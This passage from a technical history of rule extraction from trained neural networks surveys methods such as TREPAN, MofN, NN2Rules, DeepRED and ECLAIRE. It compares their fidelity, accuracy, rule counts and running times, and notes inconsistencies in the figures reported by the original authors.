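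SUBSET did much worse. On one faulty version of the first problem, it never found a correct set of rules, although the network reliably learned the problem from half the cases. A correct set needs only four short conjunctive rules, so their length cannot explain the failure. The limits on the search, or the assumption that units act as switches, are more likely causes.

### Long lists from other methods

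Craven wrote in 1996 that conjunctive descriptions of networks are "often very large and incomprehensible" and cited four works as evidence, including Towell and Shavlik's article.

In a 1988 paper, Saito and Nakano applied their method to medical diagnosis. According to Towell and Shavlik, Saito and Nakano limited rules to four conditions and still extracted more than 400 for one output unit in a network with 23 outputs. If the other outputs needed as many, the whole network would have needed more than 9,000. Towell and Shavlik warned that the method "may drown researchers in a sea of rules".

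The third work is the paper in which Thrun applied validity interval analysis to the robot-arm network. This network had only five hidden units and about fifty weights and biases, and yet 10,000 rules did not describe it completely:

| Rules extracted | Average share of joint settings covered by one rule | Share covered by all of them together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
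| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of rules added between 14 and 23 percentage points. (Thrun also writes that 11 rules were enough, on average, to cover more than half of the settings. That does not fit the 47.8 per cent for the first 100 rules.)

The figure of 10,000 overstates how many rules were needed, because the rules overlap heavily. If each covers 0.335 per cent of the settings on average, their coverage adds up to 33.5 times the whole space, and each covered setting falls under about 40 rules on average. A program that deleted redundant rules might have reached the same coverage with far fewer.

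Even then, no finite list would have been complete. Each of Thrun's rules describes a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each joint angle, but the boundary between safe and unsafe settings is curved, so any finite set of boxes leaves gaps beside it. This problem arises with numerical inputs but not with true-or-false inputs, for which a complete finite list always exists, though it may be long. Thrun's method did find compact rules for networks trained on the MONK's problems, which have true-or-false inputs.

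The last of the four is a 1994 paper by Craven and Shavlik on learning rules by querying the network. Craven cites it for the general claim but doesn't repeat its rule counts.

None of the three sets of figures gives the length of the shortest exact list of conjunctive rules. Saito and Nakano limited the length of each rule, Towell and Shavlik limited the number of rules, and Thrun stopped at 10,000 rules, with much overlap among them. The figures are good evidence that the programs of the time produced lists too long to read, but weaker evidence that no short list existed.

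Running times would help to show whether the search or the size of the extracted rule set was the tighter limit, but the experimenters published little about them. Towell and Shavlik compare their two programs by how the number of steps grows, not by running time. Thrun reports extracting rules from larger networks "in reasonable amounts of time". Craven applied TREPAN to some large networks to show that it could handle them, but did not directly measure how the computation it needed grew with the size of the problem. Saito and Nakano, like Towell and Shavlik, limited their searches in advance, so neither pair could have observed an exact search running out of time.

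### TREPAN and trees learned from the data

Short descriptions that only approximate the network are a different matter, and Craven's experiments with TREPAN offer the most detailed figures on them. He used six classification problems:

- finding the parts of bacterial DNA that code for proteins (20,000 examples)
- diagnosing heart disease (303 patients)
- predicting which syllables to stress in English words, a simplified version of a task called NETtalk (5,438 examples)
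- recognising promoters, in a larger and harder data set than Towell and Shavlik's (468 examples)
- diagnosing faults on telephone lines (2,686 examples)
- predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes, leaving out one vote to make the task harder (435 examples)

In the telephone-line task, TREPAN had to describe groups of twenty networks that voted on the answer. The groups averaged more than 10,000 weights and biases each.

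Craven compared the extracted trees with trees that two programs, C4.5 and ID2-of-3+, learned directly from the data. C4.5, one of the most widely used learning programs of the time, tests one feature at a time. ID2-of-3+, Craven's improved version of an existing program, uses M-of-N tests, as TREPAN does. All the figures come from examples the programs had not seen.

| Problem | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3+ accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
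| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 94.1% |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 96.0% |
| NETtalk | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 85.3% | 91.0% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 89.1% |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 60.4% | 89.3% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 90.8% | 96.8% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than both kinds of directly learned trees on every problem except NETtalk, where ID2-of-3+ was significantly more accurate than TREPAN. TREPAN's advantage over both was statistically significant for protein coding, heart disease and telephone faults. Craven had deliberately chosen problems on which networks outperform tree-learning programs, so the results do not show how often extraction beats learning from the data in general.

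Despite the seemingly high fidelity figures, the tree disagreed with the network at least as often as the network was wrong on the promoter and protein-coding problems. On the promoter problem, the tree disagreed with the network on 10.9 per cent of the examples, and the network was wrong on 9.4 per cent. For protein coding, both figures were 5.9 per cent. For heart disease, the tree disagreed with the network on 4 per cent of the patients, while the network was wrong about 15.5 per cent.

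Craven measured tree size by both the number of tests and the number of feature references. A test on one feature counts as one reference, and an M-of-N test counts as N. Each entry in the following table gives the number of tests first and the number of references second. The two are always equal for C4.5.

| Problem | TREPAN | C4.5 | ID2-of-3+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein coding | 9.0 / 70.5 | 153.3 | 63.3 / 344.3 |
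| Heart disease | 10.7 / 24.4 | 15.5 | 13.0 / 37.2 |
| NETtalk | 26.2 / 68.8 | 87.8 | 137.0 / 258.0 |
| Promoters | 11.7 / 105.5 | 7.0 | 13.2 / 41.3 |
| Telephone faults | 9.5 / 26.3 | 35.0 | 215.0 / 475.5 |
| Voting | 11.5 / 29.7 | 11.2 | 7.1 / 14.5 |

(For ID2-of-3+ on telephone faults, Craven prints 109.9 references in one table and 475.5 in another. A tree with 215 tests must refer to features at least 215 times, so only the second can be right.)

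The trees TREPAN extracted were smaller than both kinds of directly learned trees on protein coding, NETtalk and telephone faults, but larger than both on promoters. On promoters, TREPAN's trees referred to features about 15 times as often as C4.5's, and their advantage of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy was not statistically significant. A biologist who wanted a short description of promoters would have had good reason to run C4.5 on the data instead of extracting a tree from the network.

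Fidelity on the promoter problem hardly rose either when Craven let the trees grow to 31 tests. He attributed this to the trained networks giving significant weight to many of the 57 DNA positions, so that only a fairly large tree could represent them. Training therefore did not leave these networks with only a few important links, which would have kept an exact description short. M-of-N tests made a large difference, though. A tree with a single M-of-N test matched the promoter networks better than much larger trees that tested one feature at a time.

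On NETtalk, fidelity kept rising as the trees grew. The 26 tests in the table are close to Craven's limit of 31, so this figure partly reflects that limit, just as the size of SUBSET's lists partly reflects a setting. On telephone faults, leaving out the cases TREPAN generated raised fidelity from 89.3 to over 95 per cent.

### Networks that other people had trained

Craven also applied TREPAN to two networks whose developers had not planned to extract anything from them. To his knowledge, nobody had done this before.

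Crites and Barto had trained a network to control lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. The network decides whether each lift approaching a floor should stop or continue. The tree TREPAN extracted had only four tests, with 14 feature references in total, and chose the same action as the network in 89 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the traffic. Most disagreements occurred where the network rated the two actions almost equally. When the network clearly preferred one action, the tree nearly always chose it too. A fidelity score counts all disagreements equally, so here it makes the tree look worse than it is.

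The other network, by Weigend and colleagues, predicted whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark. They wanted to understand it, so they gave it to Craven. The extracted tree had five tests and agreed with the network on about 80 per cent of days, though the first test alone agreed nearly as often. The tree predicted the direction correctly on 60.6 per cent of days and the network on 61.6 per cent. C4.5's tree had 103 tests and was right on 52.8 per cent, the same as a rule that repeats the previous day's direction. The test period had only 216 days, and none of these differences was significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

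These two trees are the best evidence from the period that a large network can have a short, useful approximate description. They aren't evidence about exact extraction, because each got between 8 and 20 per cent of cases wrong.

### How the unit of counting changes the result

Counting rules and counting conditions can give opposite results. Craven compared MofN, TREPAN and C4.5 on NETtalk and promoters, and this time he converted all the results into rules. He trained the networks for MofN with the technique that encourages clustered weights.

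| Method | NETtalk: rules | NETtalk: conditions | Promoters: rules | Promoters: conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MofN | 17.5 | 661.9 | 8.2 | 119.6 |
| TREPAN | 15.2 | 337.0 | 6.7 | 217.7 |
| C4.5 | 233.5 | 466.5 | 23.2 | 47.3 |

On NETtalk, MofN has less than a tenth as many rules as C4.5 but about 40 per cent more conditions in total. Its rules average nearly 38 conditions each, while C4.5's average two. (Elsewhere in the thesis, Craven gives MofN's total as 616.1 conditions, which is still well above C4.5's.) On promoters, C4.5 has the most rules and the fewest conditions.

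TREPAN's figures depend on the format too. Converting a tree into an equivalent list of rules means writing out every path from the top to a leaf, so the test at the top appears in every rule. Craven therefore also counted the feature references in the original trees. For NETtalk, there were 71.7, compared with 337 in the rules.

C4.5, which learns rules directly from data without using a network, produced more than 230 rules for NETtalk. A long list of rules therefore doesn't always mean that a network is hard to describe. Sometimes the task itself has no short description in conjunctive rules, or at least none that the usual programs could find.

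### Whether anyone could read the rules

All of these counts are proxies for whether a person could understand the rules, which the experimenters did not measure. Craven acknowledges this. He assumes that, other things being equal, people understand simpler descriptions more easily, and he cites psychological studies in which people preferred simple concepts. Towell and Shavlik call understandability "an ill-defined concept" and refer to Miller's 1956 paper, known for its limit of about seven items in short-term memory. The individual rules from both of their programs were short enough to meet that standard, but Miller's limit does not establish how many such rules a reader can keep track of at once.

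Towell and Shavlik considered SUBSET's lists much less likely to be comprehensible than MofN's. But they also pointed out that the lists were smaller than many handcrafted expert systems, such as McDermott's program for configuring computers, and so were at least potentially manageable. If engineers could maintain rule sets of that size, maintaining 322 rules does not look impossible.

The comparison with expert systems is not quite fair, because people who write an expert system choose terms they already understand. SUBSET's printed rules for promoters use terms such as "Minus35a" and "Minus35b", which stand for hidden units and have no established meaning in biology. The networks in this experiment did at least start with some named units, taken from the hand-written rules.

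The original hand-written rules for promoters required a certain twist in the DNA, which Towell and Shavlik called "conformation". The rules extracted by MofN and SUBSET both left this condition out, and two other learning programs dropped it or rarely used it. From this, Towell and Shavlik concluded that the parts of the sequence involved in conformation matter less than the biological hypothesis suggested. For SUBSET, they were reading the shortened set of 36 rules rather than one of the sets with over 300.

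None of these experiments tested the rules on independent readers. The researchers could easily have given biologists both rule sets and asked them to predict the network's answer for a new sequence, or to say which change to the sequence would reverse that answer. A study of this kind from the 1990s is hard to find, although one may exist among the less accessible workshop papers.

Later researchers did run such tests, and their results suggest that other things matter besides length. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) says that lists of more than about ten rules can be "surprisingly daunting to interpret". It also describes an experiment by Lage and colleagues in which both the size of rules and the repetition of terms affected how quickly, accurately and confidently people answered questions about them. In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule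 Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) changed only how the rules looked. Some designs let people work through the rules much more efficiently, with little effect on the accuracy of their answers. Counting rules or conditions does not measure this difference, but it is still a standard way to assess comprehensibility. The review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), for example, defines comprehensibility by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

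## Later tests with faster computers and deeper networks

If slow computers had been the main obstacle in the 1990s, exact extraction should have become routine over the next two decades. Faster computers should have helped little if the exact rule lists were too long or if search time grew exponentially. In an exponential search, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more links per unit. Determining whether list length or search time was the obstacle requires cases in which an exact search finished and someone counted the rules.

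### Trying every input

The simplest global method runs the network on every possible input and writes one rule for each input that switches an output on. In *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks* (2008), Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler asked how far one can shorten such a list of rules without changing what it describes.

The answer depends on whether the network is monotone, meaning that switching an input on never switches an output off. They proved that a monotone network has exactly one list of conjunctive rules without negations or redundancy, and that this list is the shortest. Their program finds the list by testing inputs in order of how many features are on, starting with the fewest, and adding a rule only when no earlier rule covers the case.

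Other networks can have several equally short rule lists. For these networks, the program finds all the maximally general rules and then chooses among them. It can choose greedily, always adding the rule that covers the most new cases, but this does not always find the shortest list. Two greedy runs on the same example produced one list of six rules and one of five.

Lehmann and colleagues tested these programs on four small problems, using a 1.66 GHz PC:

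| Problem | True-or-false inputs | Possible conjunctive rules | Maximally general rules | Time to find them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loch Ness (a toy example) | 5 | 1,215 (for five outputs) | 5 | 0.10 s |
| MONK's problem 1 | 10 | 59,049 | 4 | 5.25 s |
| MONK's problem 2 | 10 | 59,049 | 104 | 4.45 s |
| Space shuttle landing | 8 | 6,561 | 5 | 0.44 s |

Only the Loch Ness rules came from a trained network, and the program reduced them from 72 to five. Lehmann and colleagues wrote the initial rules for the other problems directly from published data, so those results measure the program's ability to shorten a list of rules but not its ability to extract rules from a network.

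The second MONK's problem, where exactly two of six attributes must have their first value, takes 15 conjunctive rules if each condition can test whether an attribute has its first value. But Lehmann and colleagues coded four of the attributes with two inputs each. Such an attribute has its first value when both inputs are on, and another value when either is off. The number of rules needed to replace each original rule therefore doubles for every two-input attribute that must not have its first value. Six of the 15 rules have two such attributes, eight have three and one has four, which gives 6 × 4 + 8 × 8 + 1 × 16 = 104 rules.

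Finding the 104 rules took less than five seconds, but the search for the shortest list never finished because it had 2¹⁰⁴ combinations of rules to consider. A faster computer could not have shortened the list, because all 104 rules are necessary with this coding and this rule language. Each rule covers an input pattern that no other maximally general rule covers. In that pattern, exactly one of the two inputs is off for each attribute that must not have its first value.

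Lehmann and colleagues also generated 1,000 random functions for each number of inputs. The average number of maximally general rules rose from 118 for eight inputs to 262 for nine and 584 for ten. At that growth rate, a random function of twenty inputs would have about 1.8 million such rules, although a complete list need not include them all. Lehmann and colleagues expected real problems to have fewer because real problems usually follow patterns. They also thought very large problems would probably require giving up the guarantee of correctness.

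### Nested rules

A nested rule can be much shorter than an equivalent list of conjunctive rules. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, presented an exact algorithm that looks for such rules in a single threshold unit. Like Sethi and Yoo's search, it first makes all the weights positive and sorts them. It then proceeds as follows:

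1. Try to write the unit as a chain. If the largest weight reaches the threshold by itself, write "x1 or" and continue with the other inputs. If the other inputs cannot reach the threshold without x1, write "x1 and", subtract its weight from the threshold, and continue.
2. If neither is possible at some point, abandon the chain and test whether the unit is an M-of-N rule over all its inputs. It is one if the M smallest weights together reach the threshold and the M − 1 largest do not.
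3. If this also fails, treat the cases "x1 true" and "x1 false" separately, starting again from step 1 in each.

In Craven's five-input unit, x4 has no effect. Once "not x5" replaces x5, the other inputs have weights 6, 4, 4 and 4, and the weights of those that are true must sum to at least 14 for the unit to activate. The chain begins with "x1 and" but cannot continue past the three equal weights, and the whole unit is not an M-of-N rule, so the algorithm splits on x1. If x1 is false, the sum can reach only 12. If x1 is true, the other inputs must contribute at least 8, which any two of them do. The result is "x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}", the same one-line description found earlier by algebra.

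A link that has no effect on a unit's output can still complicate the extracted formula. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the weights are 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1, and the threshold is 29. The unit switches on when at least three of the first six inputs are on, whatever the seventh does. But the test in step 2 includes all seven inputs and fails, so the algorithm returns a nested formula that mentions features 34 times.

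The algorithm takes polynomial time for chains and M-of-N rules but exponential time in the worst case. Chains are rare among all possible units. Liu and colleagues' bounds give at most about 2 × 10³² chains over twenty inputs, but at least 10⁵⁷ different threshold units. Chains may be more common among trained units, since many rules in biology have this form.

The old problem of combining the rules for separate units returned in networks with hidden layers. Liu and colleagues therefore limited the rules to three conditions, as Saito and Nakano had limited theirs to four in 1988. With this limit, they obtained the same short rule from three different networks trained on the votes of 232 members of Congress. The rule classifies a member as a Democrat for voting against a freeze on physicians' fees, or for voting a particular way on three other issues. It classifies 98.3 per cent of the members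 correctly, compared with 96.9 per cent using the vote on physicians' fees alone.

A rule based on odour and spore-print colour correctly classified 99.7 per cent of 5,644 mushroom specimens as edible or poisonous. Both percentages measure accuracy on the networks' training data, not fidelity.

The length of the rule extracted from the mushroom network also depended on how long training continued. The rule stayed the same as training reduced the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, from 0.0228 to 0.00258. When the loss reached 0.00086, the rule grew to more than 20 literals, even with the limit of three conditions. Liu and colleagues suspect overfitting and advise choosing carefully when to stop training, but someone who receives a finished network cannot make that choice.

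They also proposed replacing if-then rules with probabilities, such as the probability that the output is 1 when x1 is true and x2 is false. If the hidden layer has only a few units, a program can calculate these probabilities by tallying the totals each unit can reach, as in the subset-sum example. The running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning it is polynomial in the weights' numerical values rather than in their number of digits. Liu and colleagues considered the method impractical for large hidden layers.

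Where the program is practical to run, it finds rare outputs that sampling misses. For a network designed to switch on only when all twenty inputs are true, it returned the correct probability of about one in a million, assuming each input is true half the time. A hundred random samples of 100 input combinations each never included this case. The calculation is exact for threshold units but only approximate for the smooth units that people usually train, and it assumes that the inputs are independent.

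### Exact lists from trained networks

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts rules that match a trained network on every possible input. It handles ReLU units as well as units that act as switches. A ReLU unit's output can take many values, so a rule based only on whether the unit is on loses information. NN2Rules instead divides the possible inputs into groups so that, within each group, the unit's output is a fixed weighted sum of the input features.

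Their example is a network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Each of its two hidden units has a positive output only for red tomatoes that are medium or big. The output unit switches on for these tomatoes and no others, so the rules "red and medium" and "red and big" describe the network exactly.

Combining the lists for several hidden units normally multiplies their lengths. NN2Rules avoids this by fixing an order for the features. A rule can include a value for the second feature only if it also includes one for the first, and so on. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, and their combination is the longer rule. Combining two lists of n rules therefore gives at most 2n rules instead of n².

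However, the fixed order breaks general rules into many specific ones, a problem that Lal and Mithal call fragmentation. For example, suppose a network has twenty true-or-false inputs and its output copies the last one. A single condition describes this network, but NN2Rules would have to specify all nineteen earlier inputs first, so it would need 2¹⁹ = 524,288 rules, as many as parity needs.

Lal and Mithal trained networks with two hidden layers of six and three units on four public data sets. The tasks were to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, whether a woman uses contraception, whether a nursery admits a child, and whether a car is acceptable. They counted only rules for the positive answer:

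| Data set | Possible inputs | Different positive cases in the training data | Rules in the exact list | Rules that cover a training case | Fidelity of these rules alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income | 108,864 | 1,793 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 344 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 6,663 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 414 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

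The exact list for Adult Income is seven times as long as a list of every positive case in the training data. It has to cover feature combinations that nobody in the data had, and fragmentation probably lengthens it further, so an exact description may need fewer than 12,802 rules. For Nursery, 280 rules replace a list of 6,663 cases, so a network of the same size can have a far more compact description on a different problem.

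For Adult Income, 4 per cent of the rules in the exact list agree with the network on 99.2 per cent of the test data, so the rest add little for typical cases. Omitting rules that cover no training case can matter more when someone wants to know why the network makes mistakes, but the effect differed between datasets. On the Nursery test cases that the network got wrong, the shorter list of 242 rules agreed with it only 53 per cent of the time, while a decision tree trained on the network's answers agreed 87.5 per cent of the time. On Adult Income, the shorter list reproduced 98.2 per cent of the network's errors, compared with 85.5 per cent for the tree.

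NN2Rules achieved perfect fidelity on small problems. Even for Adult Income, a program testing a thousand inputs a second could try every possible input in under two minutes. Lal and Mithal had divided each numerical feature into three ranges and dropped several other features, including race and relationship. They listed scalability as future work. Wurm later proved that checking rules is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, which makes it unlikely that any exact method will be fast on all such networks.

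### Networks with many layers

In the 2010s, networks with several hidden layers became the standard in speech recognition and computer vision. When Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, presented their method in 2016, they knew of no extraction algorithm that anyone had explicitly tested on such networks. DeepRED extends CRED, a method for networks with one hidden layer. For each class, it works backwards from the output:

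1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activation of every unit.
2. Use C4.5 to learn a decision tree that predicts the class from the last hidden layer. Its rules contain conditions such as "h2 is above 0.5".
3. For each of these conditions, learn another tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds. Repeat this until the conditions refer to the network's inputs.
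4. Merge the rules layer by layer, replacing every condition with the rules that describe it and deleting contradictions and redundant conditions.

The merging step can make the list of rules grow quickly. Suppose every rule has three conditions and four rules describe each condition. Substituting through one layer turns a single rule into 4³ = 64 rules with up to nine conditions each. Substituting through the next layer turns each of these into as many as 4⁹ rules, for a total of up to 4¹², or nearly 17 million. Deleting contradictory and redundant rules reduces this number, but the program has to generate them first.

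Zilke and colleagues limited each tree to a depth of ten and tried removing unimportant inputs before extraction. Their test networks were still small. The network with the most inputs took 784 pixels and distinguished the handwritten digit 1 from other digits, but its two hidden layers had only ten and five units.

Zilke and colleagues also built a network by hand that computes parity on eight inputs. A learner that sees only inputs and outputs needs all 256 cases to get parity right, because it can't infer the output for one case from the others. They gave DeepRED 150 cases and report that it extracted rules for this network successfully. This probably worked because the layers, with 8, 8, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 2 units, compute parity in stages. A few examples are enough to learn each stage, so looking inside the network reduced the number of examples needed. It could not shorten an exact rule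 list, since parity on eight inputs still takes 128 conjunctive rules.

In later work from the same group, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz made extraction easier by retraining the network first (*Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*). As with the pruning methods of the 1990s, the rules describe the altered network rather than the original.

The merging step was still a serious obstacle in 2021. In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) counted only two decompositional methods that could handle arbitrary deep networks, DeepRED and its optimised version, REM-D. The running time of both grows exponentially with network depth and training set size. They considered both methods impractical for very deep networks or large training sets, though they were introducing a replacement.

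Their replacement, ECLAIRE, avoids the multiplication by replacing whole rules instead of single conditions. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations. It then takes the complete "if" part of each rule, labels each training example by whether it satisfies that part, and learns rules that predict these labels directly from the inputs. If four rules over the inputs replace each of ten intermediate rules, the result is 40 rules, however many conditions the intermediate rules had.

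With C5.0, the successor to C4.5, as its rule learner, ECLAIRE has a running time of

O(d · N³ · m)

where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training examples and m the largest number of units in any layer, including the inputs. Doubling the depth therefore doubles the bound, while doubling the training data multiplies it by eight.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data, two breast-cancer tasks, two large data sets from particle physics and a letter-recognition task. They used a 2016 laptop with 16 GB of memory and stopped any experiment that ran longer than six hours. They report that ECLAIRE consistently produced more accurate rule sets than the existing methods, with fewer and shorter rules, and used orders of magnitude less time and memory.

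All these methods ran on the same kind of hardware, so the gain came from the algorithm. Like the fast methods of the 1990s, ECLAIRE gives up exactness, because it learns from a sample and does not guarantee that its rules match the network on other inputs. The bound on its running time doesn't ensure a short list of rules either. Each tree could have as many leaves as there are training examples, so the procedure allows up to d·N² rules for d hidden layers and N training examples, or three million for three layers and 1,000 examples.

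### Accuracy and complexity in image classifiers

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) measured how much accuracy one must give up to get readable rules, taking one layer at a time. Convolutional networks are image classifiers whose early units each respond to a small patch of the image.

To describe a unit, their program chooses a cut-off above which the unit counts as "on", does the same for the units that feed into it, and sorts these by the size of their weights. It then tries every M-of-N rule over the N strongest inputs, for every N. This requires only about n² trials for n inputs, and the program can run them in parallel. It chooses the rule with the lowest value of

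error + β × complexity

where a larger β favours simpler rules. The complexity of an M-of-N rule reflects its length when written as conjunctive rules, which contain M·C(N,M) conditions altogether. Odense and d'Avila Garcez take the logarithm of this number and divide it by the largest possible value for the layer, so complexity ranges from 0 to 1.

For one unit in a network trained on images of clothing, the most complex rule was "at least 5 of 13", which stands for 6,435 conditions. A moderate penalty reduced it to "at least 3 of 4" (12 conditions), and a heavy penalty to a single condition. The reported errors for the three rules are 0.025, 0.043 and 0.13 per cent. These are probably fractions, meaning 2.5, 4.3 and 13 per cent, because another error printed as 0.013 per cent appears to correspond to a tabulated accuracy of 98.7 per cent.

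To see how much the restriction to M-of-N rules reduces accuracy, they compared their program with CORELS, which finds the best list of rules for given limits on length and coverage. On the first layer of a small network for the Cars data, CORELS reached 93.4 per cent accuracy and the M-of-N search reached 90.3 per cent, with similar complexity and a running time of one second each. CORELS took half an hour when they allowed it two conditions per rule and adjusted its other settings.

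Another test network learned to recognise promoters, the task Towell and Shavlik had used in 1993. It had a single layer of 25 hidden units. Despite nearly three decades of faster hardware, the optimal search, CORELS, ran out of memory on this network even when limited to one condition per rule. The M-of-N search finished in 700 seconds with 89 per cent accuracy.

For larger networks, the result depended on the layer. The final layer, called the softmax layer, turns the last hidden activations into a probability for each class. These are the average results for that layer in three networks:

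| Images | Complexity, no penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Complexity, β = 0.1 | Accuracy, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Clothing | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

Complexity is a logarithm, so small differences in it represent large differences in the number of conditions. The final layer of the digit network has 128 inputs, so a complexity of 0.7 corresponds to roughly 10²⁷ conditions, about as many as in "at least 45 of 90 units". At a complexity of 0.06, the number falls to a little over 200, as in "at least 3 of 9". Reducing accuracy by 0.9 percentage points shortens the conjunctive description by a factor of about 10²⁵.

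The accuracies are less impressive than they seem because each rule concerns only one class. With ten digits, a rule that always outputs "not a 3" is right about 90 per cent of the time. The rules' conditions also refer to hidden units, which a reader would still have to interpret. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest combining the rules with methods that show which parts of an image activate a unit.

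Rules that agree closely with a network on ordinary images can still disagree with it on altered ones. In a further experiment, Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 images so that the digit network misclassified all of them. When M-of-N rules replaced the output layer, the system classified 376 correctly. They present this as a possible gain in robustness, but it also means the rules and the network disagreed on at least 37.6 per cent of these images.

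The hidden layers were much harder to describe. In the digit networks, the rules for the layer just before the output were the least satisfactory, and their errors remained high even when complexity was not penalized. Odense and d'Avila Garcez attribute this to many inputs that hardly matter individually but have a large effect together. They also found that rules for a network with tanh units, which level off at both ends like logistic units, could be much simpler than those for a ReLU network without losing much accuracy.

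Training also made a difference. They trained the hidden layers of a third digit network as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, and added the output layer afterwards. Its hidden layers were generally easier to describe than those of the other two networks, but they found no accurate rules of any complexity for its output layer. (Their abstract nevertheless lists autoencoders among the networks whose softmax layer is easy to explain.)

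These were small image classifiers, not the transformers behind today's language models. Even so, Odense and d'Avila Garcez concluded that extracting rules may be impossible as a general way of explaining a network's internal logic. They left open whether a better search could find simpler and more accurate rules for the hidden layers, because their program considers only M-of-N rules and adds inputs in order of weight. When inputs are correlated, it can miss the best M-of-N rule.

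## What the researchers themselves said was wrong

Odense and d'Avila Garcez reached their pessimistic conclusion about rule extraction in 2020. Earlier researchers had described their difficulties in surveys and position papers, mostly between 1994 and 2005. They complained about slow searches and long lists of rules, but also about rules that experts had no use for, methods that worked only on special networks, and confusion over what the rules were for. Faster computation would have done little to fix several of these problems.

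### Early complaints

Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, hardly treated computation as a problem. He was more concerned that each early study explained only one network. Bochereau and Bourgine, for example, had trained a network to choose the opening call in bridge from a player's hand. One hidden unit tracked the number of points in the hand and others counted the cards in each suit, which allowed the researchers to derive bidding rules. Baron objected that this knowledge was specific to bridge and that the study gave no general method for extracting it.

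Gallant's medical system was more general. It produced if-then rules from a network whose units stood for symptoms, diseases and treatments, and doctors judged the rules reasonable. But according to Baron, Gallant saw it as a tool for the engineers who build expert systems, not a replacement for them, because many of the rules it could produce were not relevant. Baron added that the quality of a set of rules was still hard to measure.

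The cleanest result in Baron's survey came from RuleNet, a network built for rule extraction. It learned artificial rules for rearranging strings of letters, and its designers recovered exactly as many rules as they had used to generate the strings. Baron noted that this was not a real-world problem.

Baron wrote in his account of the bridge study that "a simple algorithm" could list every combination of inputs that activates a unit. The number of combinations can double with each added input, but Bochereau and Bourgine had first averaged similar weights, much as MofN does.

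Researchers with larger networks were more concerned about how much computation searching required. Towell and Shavlik thought an unlimited subset search could reproduce only simple networks on small problems. A year later, Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, described the existing methods as searches and reported that their own learning-based method was more efficient in experiments.

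By 1995, the standard scheme for comparing extraction methods included algorithmic complexity. Duch's tutorial notes, *Understanding the data*, list it among the criteria of Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, along with special training schemes, which covers whether a method works only on networks trained in a particular way.

The scheme includes algorithmic complexity, so its creators expected some methods to need more computation than others, but that doesn't show that they considered computation the field's main problem. The scheme also covers the quality of the extracted rules, and in 2004 Zhou described this part as the prevailing framework. Its four measures are fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency. Consistency means that rules extracted after different training sessions classify test cases in the same way. A method can do well on all four measures without anyone trying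 it on a large network.

### Craven's diagnosis

Craven's four requirements were different. He wanted extracted descriptions to be comprehensible and faithful, and extraction methods to be scalable and general. A scalable method had to work on networks with many inputs, units and links. A general method had to work without special training or a particular network design. He presented TREPAN as both broadly applicable and scalable, "unlike previous work in this area", so in his view every earlier method lacked at least one of the two.

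The complaint about generality is partly an indirect complaint about computation, because several researchers had restricted the networks to avoid an exponential search, as with Blasig's training scheme and the clustered weights that MofN relies on. For the user, the two problems are still separate, because someone who receives a finished network can't apply a method that requires retraining it, however fast the method runs.

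In his introduction, Craven says he will concentrate on predictive accuracy and comprehensibility, and he lists a learning algorithm's efficiency among the criteria that mostly don't concern him. He did analyse TREPAN's running time, but his case against the earlier methods is based more on how they work than on timed comparisons.

A year later, Craven and Shavlik wrote that people seldom used neural networks for data mining because the models were incomprehensible and took a long time to train. Training time is a computational complaint, but a better extraction method would not have helped with it, because the network has to be trained before rules can be extracted. A program such as C4.5 avoids this step by building a tree directly from the data.

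### Too many techniques and too little impact

In 1997, Tickle and colleagues saw a "proliferation of techniques" and argued that the field needed a rigorous taxonomy if ideas were to spread systematically. The following year, Tickle and colleagues observed that most techniques extracted rules from feed-forward networks. According to Zhou, they added a category to the 1995 scheme, mainly for methods that extract finite-state automata from recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. (A finite-state automaton is a simple machine that reads a sequence one symbol at a time.)

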